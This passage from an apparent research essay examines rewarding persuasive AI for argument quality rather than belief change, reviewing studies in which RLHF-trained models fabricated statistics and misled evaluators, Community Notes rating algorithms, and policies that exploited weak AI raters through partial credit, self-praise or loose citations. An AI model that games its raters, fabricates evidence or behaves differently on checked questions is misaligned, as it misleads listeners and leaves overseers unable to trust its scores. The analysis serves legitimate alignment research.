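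A quality reward removes part of this complaint, because it doesn't select topics by the votes they bring in. But a rubric that credits relevance to the listener will still encourage the AI to choose topics to suit each listener, which looks similar from outside. The bridge AI might talk to shopkeepers about delivery lorries and to commuters about journey times, and never tell either group that the road will close for a year. Each conversation could earn a high score. A rater would need to compare conversations to see the problem, and q(c, a) doesn't include any such comparison.

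The last case is about standing. Bertha has recently learned she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, who barely knows her, has a firm opinion and excellent reasons for it, and offers them without being asked. Alice may be right, and Bertha might well find her convincing, but it isn't Alice's place to say so. Speaking up before Bertha decides intrudes on her thinking, and speaking up afterward might be worse, since it implies that she chose badly and could leave her doubting herself. Mitchell and Douglas think a close friend could properly say the same things, or that Alice could if she offered them only as suggestions.

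This applies directly to chatbots, which are strangers to most of the people they talk to. The fault is in the decision to argue, which a score for the argument doesn't measure. The score may even encourage arguing when the chatbot shouldn't. In the bridge rubric, an empty reply scored 4 out of 14 while the honest argument scored 11, and a policy trained on such scores learns that saying something good is always better than saying nothing. Raters would need to be able to prefer a reply that asks a question or leaves the subject alone.

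An effect reward has all of these problems and also rewards fabrication, so none of this favours it. But Mitchell and Douglas do undermine the inference from "this AI only gives good reasons" to "there is nothing wrong with what it does".

### A deployer who still wants the effect

A deployer might adopt a quality reward because good arguments sell well or because a scandal over fabricated claims would be expensive, rather than because it values good argument for its own sake. Such a deployer looks a lot like Gorin's politician, who reasons with voters because reasoning works.

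Klenk's account supports different verdicts on the system's choice of message and the deployer's choice of reward. The system sent the inspection report instead of the false petition claim because of the reasons in the report, while the deployer chose a quality reward over an effect reward because of the revenue. Klenk's discussion of recommender systems suggests judging the messages by how the system selects them, whatever the designers intended, and by that standard the messages are not manipulative. The politician example suggests that the deployer is still manipulating people.

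Many people doubt that an AI can intend anything, so McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, treats the technology's purveyor as the persuader and adapts Mitchell and Douglas's definition to fit. The purveyor persuades rationally if it uses the AI to give people reasons and intends those reasons to change their minds. A company that wants people to buy its product because of good reasons the AI gives them is therefore a rational persuader, though it may be a manipulator on Klenk's definition.

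The motive behind the reward matters less to the listener, who gets the same message either way. I think it matters mainly as a warning about what the deployer might do next. A deployer that uses good arguments because they sell has no reason to continue if tricks start to sell better. It can also make effect the aim again without changing the reward formula.

A company that trains only on quality rewards can still select for persuasiveness when it chooses between finished models. Suppose it trains 20 policies with slightly different quality rubrics, tests them on customers, and keeps the most persuasive. If the policies' true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the tests are accurate, the winner will on average be about 1.9 points more persuasive than a typical policy. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of replies.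 The extra persuasion might come from clearer explanations or from something the raters can't see, and the company's selection rule doesn't distinguish between them.

A deployer could also prompt the finished model to get the signature by any means. Nobody has tested how well training on quality would hold up against such a prompt.

The deployer's selfish motive is therefore a strong objection only if it affects how models are selected. To prevent that, someone outside the sales department has to control the rubric and decide which model to release, without looking at which one persuades best. The deployer could still measure belief change to watch for problems.

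### Reasons that the listener can assess

Good raters may know much more than the listener. Suppose the raters are structural engineers, and the highest-scoring reply contains a correct calculation of the stress on the bridge's remaining supports. The resident can't follow the calculation, but it may persuade her anyway because it looks like an expert's work. The reasons are excellent, but they didn't change her mind, so the persuasion isn't rational by Mitchell and Douglas's definition, even though every rater was right.

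Listeners can't reasonably be expected to check everything for themselves. McKenna observes that people often assess an empirical argument by assessing whoever gives it, and that hardly anyone could manage without relying on others. The resident can reasonably trust an engineer, but needs information that supports that trust, such as who did the calculation, who paid for it and whether other engineers agree. A panel of specialists may not think to ask for this information.

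The problem fits a distinction that Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca draw in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). They call an argument persuasive if the speaker claims only that it holds for a particular audience, and convincing if the speaker claims that every rational being would accept it. They call all rational beings, imagined as one group, the universal audience. An appeal to party loyalty might persuade the party's members, but nobody would offer it to the universal audience.

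An effect reward trains an AI to persuade in this sense, one particular audience at a time. Supporters of a quality reward can say that it trains the AI to convince, with the raters standing in for the universal audience. The raters aren't the AI's target, so an argument that works only by playing on this resident's anxieties shouldn't sway them.

The standard objection is that nobody has ever met the universal audience, so speakers have to imagine it and will imagine people rather like themselves. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accept that individuals and cultures each have their own conception of it. A panel of ten crowd workers, or of three engineers from the same university, is still a particular audience, even if its members are third parties.

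They also noticed that a speaker who fails to persuade someone can always dismiss that person as stupid or abnormal, which keeps the universal audience unanimous. IBM's weighted average is uncomfortably similar, because it gives less weight to raters who tend to disagree with the others. The universal audience is an ideal of what all reasonable people ought to accept, which votes can't establish however they are counted.

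Still, the objection is weaker against a panel of raters than against a single speaker. A speaker's universal audience exists only in his head, where no one can inspect it, while a designer has to recruit real people and write guidelines for them. Any panel will still reflect somebody's idea of a reasonable audience. But if the designer publishes the guidelines and describes the raters, critics can point out that every rater was a homeowner, or that the guidelines told raters to discount religious reasons, and ask for a different panel.

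Better panels don't solve the engineer problem, which depends on whether *this* listener can assess the reasons. A designer could bring her back into the evaluation by testing her understanding rather than her belief. After the conversation, the system could ask her to explain why the argument favours a new bridge and what evidence would count against it, then reward the AI based on the quality of her answer, whichever side she took. People who understand an argument may be more likely to accept it, so persuasive effect would probably still influence the reward. But the AI would receive the full reward even if a resident understood everything and stayed opposed.

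### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna's main worry is about the mix of arguments people hear, and it doesn't depend on the quality of any particular argument. People can't think of every consideration themselves, so they rely on others for arguments, through conversation and institutions such as newspapers, universities and think tanks. McKenna calls this the marketplace of arguments and hopes for a representative sample from it, with the main arguments on every side and weaker ones in proportion.

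AI threatens this because it removes the labour of producing arguments. A person needs time to work out an argument and get it published, whereas a company with a suitable model can produce an enormous number of arguments, or of "arguers for hire", within minutes. Very few companies can afford to build such models, so those few could determine which arguments most people encounter. They could do harm even without bad intentions, because promoting only what they sincerely believed would also distort the balance. The AI wouldn't have to be exceptionally persuasive either. McKenna assumed that it was roughly as persuasive as people, and Hackenburg and colleagues' later results comparing AI with debaters and canvassers make the worry more pressing.

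A quality reward doesn't fix any of this, because it improves individual arguments without changing who sends them or how many they send. Ten thousand careful arguments for the bridge and twelve against are still a distorted sample. The reward may even make the distortion harder to resist, since readers can dismiss thousands of bad arguments more easily than thousands of respectable ones. And if the leading companies adopted similar raters and guidelines, one panel's idea of a good argument would shape much of public debate.

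*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises a related worry about an AI that is far more persuasive than people but not reliably truthful. If its arguments are everywhere, people have less justification for the beliefs they form through argument, because being convinced is no longer much evidence that the conclusion is right.

Suppose, for example, that an undecided listener hears a convincing argument for 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Hearing one doubles the odds that the claim is true, so her confidence should rise from 50% to about 67%. If an AI can produce a convincing argument for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, hearing one should raise her confidence only to about 51%.

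A quality reward could help here, though not with McKenna's main worry. The numbers depend on the gap between true and false claims, and a standard that arguments for false claims usually fail would preserve that gap. But good scores within an assigned side are not enough. If the AI always gives the best available case for whatever it is told to argue, and that case usually sounds convincing, the gap disappears. The listener would also need to know the score, or at least know that a low-scoring argument would not have reached her.

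McKenna also doubts that any agreed conditions on persuasive AI would settle the political dispute about it. Suppose a health agency uses a chatbot to encourage people to take a new vaccine, and the conditions require true premises and valid arguments. People who think the vaccine's risks outweigh its benefits will deny that the premises are true. A panel of raters gives both sides something definite to argue about, and courts and scientific journals are useful despite similar disputes. But somebody has to appoint the panel, and if the agency does, sceptics who distrust it are unlikely to trust the raters.

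## Human raters as the new audience to win over

Real raters miss some fabricated surveys and give some credit for a confident tone, and training can teach the policy to exploit any mistake they make regularly. According to the displacement objection, a quality reward therefore still produces an AI that is good at winning people over, but the people are now the raters.

The objection applies even to well-qualified raters. A developer who wants an AI to be better at moral philosophy would naturally have it write arguments, ask professional philosophers to score them, and reward the ones that score well. This trains the AI to write what philosophers approve of, which is good philosophy only to the extent that their judgement is reliable. Someone can eventually inspect the supports in the bridge example, but there is no agreed way to check whether a moral argument was right, so an AI could become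 much better at impressing philosophers than at philosophy before anyone noticed. Carlsmith also suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy, especially ethics, may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research.

### How selection picks up errors

A simple model shows how much of a high score is likely to be deserved. Suppose that

score = soundness + rater error

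where the error covers everything in the score apart from soundness, such as credit for fluent writing. Across the policy's drafts, soundness and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations s and e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

With best-of-n sampling, the winning draft has an expected score of m√(s² + e²), where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 drafts, the minimum that Hackenburg and colleagues used at each turn, m is about 1.63. Soundness accounts for a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in scores, and on average for the same fraction of the winner's score. This gives

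expected soundness = m · s² / √(s² + e²)

expected error = m · e² / √(s² + e²)

| Best of 12 drafts | Expected soundness | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect raters (s = 1, e = 0) | 1.63 | 0 |
| Error varies as much as soundness (s = 1, e = 1) | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Error varies twice as much (s = 1, e = 2) | 0.73 | 2.91 |

Even in the last row, the winning draft is sounder than an average one, so the objection doesn't show that selecting on quality ratings is useless. But soundness makes up only a fifth of the winner's score, so a developer who looked only at scores would think the arguments had improved five times as much as they had.

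Drawing more drafts doesn't change these proportions. With 1,000 drafts, m is about 3.24, and the last row becomes 1.45 for soundness and 5.80 for error. That row may also be more typical than it looks, because drafts of the same reply tend to differ little in soundness.

A normal distribution also leaves out rare, large mistakes. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a fabrication that raters never catch and that outscores every honest draft, like the invented survey in the rubric example. Selecting from more drafts then makes the arguments worse. A system that sends its first draft sends a fabrication 2% of the time, but this rises to 22% if it sends the highest-scoring of 12 drafts and 87% if it sends the highest-scoring of 100.

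With reinforcement learning, the fabrication no longer has to turn up by chance, since a policy rewarded for it will write more like it. The condition of the bridge limits how sound a case for it can be. Once every draft makes the best available case, s is zero, and any further rise in the score comes from the raters' mistakes.

### What reaches the listener

Whether the raters' mistakes harm the listener depends on whether she would make them too.

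Suppose neither the raters nor the resident would question a precise-looking statistic about metal fatigue. The policy learns to supply such statistics, which mislead her as they misled the raters. She may even be worse off than with an AI trained on an effect reward, because the rater-trained AI can truthfully tell her that independent reviewers rated its arguments highly. Such shared weaknesses are probably common, since raters are people too. Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners were poor at noticing false claims, and raters without access to sources may do no better.

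Other weaknesses are found mainly in raters. Someone who scores arguments all day may come to favour long replies, neat structure or a routine paragraph about limitations. Philosophers might favour the vocabulary of their own school. The resident then gets a padded or slightly odd message that has little effect on her beliefs. The harm is that the selection process has partly rewarded padding instead of better reasons.

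The resident also has weaknesses that the raters don't share. She may be anxious about what her neighbours think, or lonely enough to go along with anyone friendly. An effect reward encourages the policy to find and exploit these weaknesses. Appeals to them are unlikely to move the raters, so a quality reward doesn't encourage the policy to look for them. Displacement doesn't cancel this gain, but the designer can lose it by asking raters to reward tailoring. If a criterion gives credit for addressing the listener's personal concerns, a reply that plays on her worry about the neighbours could score well as considerate.

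Rewarding an AI for how raters judge its arguments, rather than for how far it persuades listeners, therefore removes its incentive to exploit weaknesses that only listeners have. It also creates an incentive to exploit weaknesses that only raters have, and leaves the incentive to exploit weaknesses that both groups share. The change seems to benefit listeners, since the raters' own quirks do them fairly little harm, as long as the raters' endorsement doesn't make listeners too trusting. The benefit is smaller the more of the listeners' weaknesses the raters share.

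### Evaluators with three minutes

The best-known experiment on whether training for approval teaches a model to fool people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers already knew the correct answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was right.

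The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's evaluations of answers and supporting arguments. The other was more general and came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

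New evaluators then judged the models' answers to 250 questions and 250 programming problems, both before and after training. Thirty-five people experienced in careful reading judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes per answer and the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the ability to run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

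| | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes before and after training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

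Both the original question-answering model and the trained one invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was convincing, while the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model was also more consistent, whereas the original sometimes switched partway through an argument from defending one answer to defending the other. Programs written after training were harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass all the tests an evaluator wrote.

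What the trained models learned also worked on the evaluators, whose judgements had not shaped the reward models. The experiment is therefore relevant to a persuader trained on raters' scores, whose listeners would not be those raters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting models misled people far less often.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this may come from bugs in the training setup. They found that the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, nearly nine in ten questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have identified a correct answer, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to raise the score. In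 their rerun with the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the policy and the general reward model the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, to over 70%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

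The critique by Chandna and colleagues is limited because they retrained models in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect in programming, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original team replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

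The human results still show that people can be misled by a model trained against a reward that can't check the facts. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. The critique is encouraging for a quality reward because it suggests that a model that can find the right answer will do so if the reward model can check it.

But an AI with an assigned side can't always take that route. If the evidence favours repairing the bridge and the campaign has told the AI to argue for a new one, it can't give the right answer, just as the model with the shortened passages couldn't. To get a higher score, it again has to make a wrong answer look good. Even if raters with access to the evidence gave every such argument a low score, GRPO would still reinforce whichever one fooled them most.

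### Better conditions for raters

Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so their experiment can't show how much more time would help. But the correct answers to their reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could evaluate this material if they had long enough.

Slower ratings mean fewer ratings. Suppose half an hour is enough for either ten quick ratings or one careful one. Quick ratings have e = 2, an error variance of 4, and half of that variance comes from mistakes that all quick raters share. Averaging ten of them shrinks the other half to 0.2, for a total of 2.2. The top-rated of 12 drafts then has an expected soundness of 0.91. If the careful rating has e = 1, the figure is 1.15. Even an unlimited number of quick ratings would reach only 0.94, because averaging can't remove the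 shared mistakes. With these invented numbers, one careful rating works better, but ten quick ones would work better if quick raters' mistakes were mostly independent.

Raters also need sources, because extra time alone won't help them much with a false statistic. But sources can still mislead them. Wen and colleagues' trained model also supported wrong answers with real fragments of the passage taken out of context, which was hard to spot even for evaluators who checked the quotations. A rater has to read enough of the inspection report to see that the sentence right after the quoted one about corrosion calls it superficial.

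A third remedy is to keep raters from knowing which side the AI was told to argue. The message usually makes that obvious, so the designer would have to split the argument into parts. One rater could check whether two of the six supports are corroded, while another judges how strong a reason such damage is to replace a bridge. Neither would see the campaign's conclusion. But somebody still has to judge whether the parts together are enough to justify that conclusion.

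Comparing only drafts that argue the same side cancels out a rater's general preference for that side. But if liking the conclusion makes her check the evidence less carefully, she can't tell the honest drafts from the fabricated ones.

The designer could also use questions with known answers to penalise arguments that are convincing but wrong. The reward would be +q when the conclusion is correct and −q when it is provably false, so the higher raters scored a false argument, the larger the penalty would be. This addresses the displacement problem directly, but it works only where someone can prove the answer. What the policy learns from these questions might not carry over to moral philosophy or to whether a town should replace its bridge. A capable policy might also learn to recognise the questions with known answers and behave differently on the rest.

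### Raters who usually disagree

If raters share a weakness because they are alike, the designer can recruit raters who differ. The largest working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then fits a model to all the ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the predicted rating of note n by rater u:

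r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is in general. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's own helpfulness. A note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. A note between those values needs more ratings.

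The system infers raters' viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without being given labels for left or right, and in practice these viewpoints closely match political leanings. In the following invented example, 80% of the raters are in one camp (fᵤ = 1) and 20% are in the other (fᵤ = −1). The baseline μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0).

| | Larger camp's rating | Smaller camp's rating | Average rating | fₙ | iₙ |
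|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Broadly accepted note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The one-sided note has the higher average, but X would show only the other one. The real calculation also penalises large values, and it penalises iₙ five times as heavily as it does viewpoint and slant. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, so a note needs support from both camps to get a high iₙ.

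Using iₙ as the quality score for a persuasive AI would remove much of the reward for flattering one political camp. It would do less about mistakes people make regardless of their politics, such as trusting an official-looking citation. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's version places viewpoints on a single line, to avoid reading patterns into noise. A panel balanced on that line could still consist entirely of homeowners, or of people who don't know what corrosion does to a bridge.

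The procedure also drops raters who score low on helpfulness. It fits the model once, uses the results to score how helpful each rater has been, and fits the model again without the low scorers (*COMMUNITYNOTES*, 2025). This probably removes careless and hostile raters but, like IBM's weighted average, it could also penalise someone who dissents because she checks the sources.

Letting raters explain their judgements could preserve what an informed rater knows. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which a version of the language model Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about whether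 a post deserved a note. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were associated with the largest gains in helpfulness. That finding comes from only 285 revisions and measures helpfulness by ratings, but it is consistent with the idea that one informed objection can be more useful than a vote. Collaborative notes still reached helpful status less often than other notes, partly because few people rated them.

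Requiring agreement across camps can keep out useful information. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly nine in ten posts with a proposed note never got one with enough support from people of differing views. Some of those notes were presumably poor, but others contained useful information. A persuader trained on iₙ would have little reason to make a sound argument that one camp refuses to accept. On a divisive question, it might learn to offer only points that both camps already agree on.

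### Training note-writers on the ratings

*Supernotes* also tested selecting notes by predicted cross-viewpoint ratings. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes that combined information from existing ones. A model trained on 2.1 million real ratings predicted how each member of a randomly chosen jury of contributors would rate every candidate, and the Community Notes formula turned those predictions into a score. This is best-of-n sampling with a quality reward. The system also discarded notes that expressed opinions, and it ruled out invented sources by discarding notes with a link that no existing note had used.

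On 100 posts, participants preferred the winning note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. They rated it more helpful than an ordinary AI summary 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury seems to have added something beyond GPT-4o-mini's ability to summarise. However, the participants judged how helpful and clear the notes were, which is close to what the system had selected for. The result would look much the same if the jury and the participants were impressed by the same superficial features.

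Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed moving from selection to training. In their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model predicts how various kinds of users would rate a note, and the estimate of iₙ based on those predictions is the reward. They list the displacement objection as a risk, which they call "helpfulness hacking". A model could learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that win approval without being accurate. They add that this risk may grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

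They also worry that a model would settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest an extra reward for notes that are new in style or approach. That might reduce the blandness, but a novel note can be just as inaccurate.

X now uses an AI writer trained on this kind of data, called the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data to write notes like those people have found helpful. The researchers don't specify whether this training used reinforcement learning. The other model is the ordinary Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt.

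Ratings also guide most of the later steps. Each model writes up to three candidate notes, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks each model's best. Another version of Grok, trained to predict which notes will reach helpful status, rejects unpromising ones. After publication, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Some steps are closer to fact-checking. One filter compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources, for example to confirm that a source contains the picture the note traces to it.

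In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. This is a clear success by the community's own standard. But the evaluation measures ratings, speed and views, not accuracy, so a writer that had learned to exploit raters could produce the same figures.

Some evidence about the raters is reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues that examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. But the study appeared before X allowed AI writers, and the displacement objection is about what happens once models are trained to win the ratings.

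Good ratings don't require such training either. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a prompted AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while for right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01. Raters' tags suggested they found the AI's language more neutral and its sources better. The Community Writer's success could therefore come largely from Grok's general ability rather than the extra training.

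X may already have the notes needed to test for displacement. When both of the Community Writer's models produced a note that passed every filter, the system submitted the trained model's note. On a random 10% of posts, it could also submit the prompted model's note. Fact-checkers could check the accuracy of these pairs without knowing which model wrote each note. If the trained model's notes got higher ratings but were no more accurate, that would be a sign of displacement in a system that millions of people use. The two models also have different prompts, so the training might not be the cause of a gap in accuracy.

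## AI raters: how they are exploited and what reduces it

Community Notes has a large pool of volunteers, but few developers could find enough people to rate everything a persuader writes during training. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 conversations and the persuader drafts 16 replies in each. At ten minutes per rating, rating every reply once would take about 26,700 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person.

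Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about their research at Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), gives two reasons to expect more use of AI raters. The first is that no program can score qualities such as good writing or taste. The second is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for people to read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect today's models to supply the rewards for the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results.

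The drawback is that an AI rater's mistakes are consistent enough for a policy to learn to rely on them.

### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's reward came from such mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they did one training run with a weak rater (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

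Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training rater now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the rater newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

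| Training rater | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak rater, the panel judged most of the new credit undeserved. The initial rates of 39% and 63% probably include some ordinary error, because a verdict that has just changed from "not met" to "met" is more likely than most to be a mistake, even if the policy has learned nothing. The increase from those rates is better evidence of exploitation. The true rates could also be higher than those in the table, since a case isn't counted if even one panel member makes the same mistake as the training rater.

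The scores from the weak rater kept rising throughout training, while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, an outside check made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak rater peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong rater was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in exploitation when trained on the medical questions with the weak rater.

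### Three kinds of mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, then sorted the descriptions into three types, which were about equally common.

In 36.0% of cases, the rater gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a rubric for the bridge argument asked the AI to raise the objection about cost and answer it, the rater would accept a reply that only raised it. In another 34.6%, the rater credited something the answer never said. If the criterion was to explain why repairs would fail and the reply mentioned only the corrosion, a rater that knows what corrosion does to steel might fill in the explanation and mark the criterion as met. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, such as accepting a national survey of old bridges when the criterion asked for this bridge's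 inspection report.

The weak rater made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions barely changed during training. A stronger rater therefore seems to make fewer mistakes, but not different ones. (GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so one of the models whose verdicts defined the mistakes also explained them.)

Splitting compound criteria can reduce the first type. The second type is harder to prevent when the rater scores arguments, because people often leave premises unstated and a fair-minded reader fills them in. If the rater does the same, the policy can leave out support that the listener needs and still get credit for it.

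### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

A rater can apply a rubric correctly and still favour worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's medical answers with those of the policy trained using the strong rater. The panel's models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

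The judges without rubrics also scored the answers on a seven-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained policy's answers were much longer, and AI raters often favour length, so length bias can't easily explain why these judges preferred the untrained model.

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was on avoiding faults or getting facts right. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to meeting 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second kind. Its answers made more factual claims, including more incorrect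 ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

Rewarding persuasive effect can also encourage a policy to pack in claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with human listeners. A rubric that mostly credits content can bring back this incentive, which rewarding argument quality was supposed to remove. The hypothetical bridge rubric is better in this respect because half of its weight is on acceptable premises and the absence of fabricated evidence. But it has no criterion against padding, and it is much harder to list every way an argument can mislead than to list what a good argument should contain.

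Here too, using a stronger rater instead of the weak one roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons when the judges had no rubric.

### Which mistakes a policy exploits first

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a rater's biases a policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a bias of their own. Their reward was

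reward = ordinary AI rater's score + 0.5 · bonus

The bonus was 1 if an answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers tried each one on both instruction following and medical question answering, using a policy with 4 billion parameters.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Its reward kept climbing while the ordinary rater's score stalled or fell. In the other two runs, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the policy's answers for the policy to discover the bonus. Exploitation could leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

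The starting point varied from step 68 to step 478 and seems to depend on how often the feature appeared in good answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful answers have a feature (odds of 1 to 4) and 10% of unsuccessful ones do (odds of 1 to 9), the odds ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
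|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

On both tasks, exploitation began earlier for features with higher ratios. This may be because training reinforces features that often accompany good answers, so the policy soon produces them often enough to learn that the feature alone earns reward.

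Six runs of one small model are not much evidence, but the pattern, if it holds, would be a problem for a quality reward. Sound arguments often name a source or mention an objection, so a rater that gives too much credit for any citation may be easier to exploit than one that gives too much credit for boasting. The designer can't simply remove sources and objections from the rubric, because they are part of what makes an argument good.

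In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive wording also led AI raters to give higher scores to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

### Better raters and changing rubrics

Using a stronger rater is the most straightforward remedy, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results support it, but it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the price of their stronger rater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for periodic checks.

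Using a stronger rater also has limits. Mahmoud and colleagues' main policy had 7 billion parameters and its strong rater had 120 billion, but a company training its best model has no better model to rate it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that enough training against any fixed rater, however intelligent, will expose its flaws.

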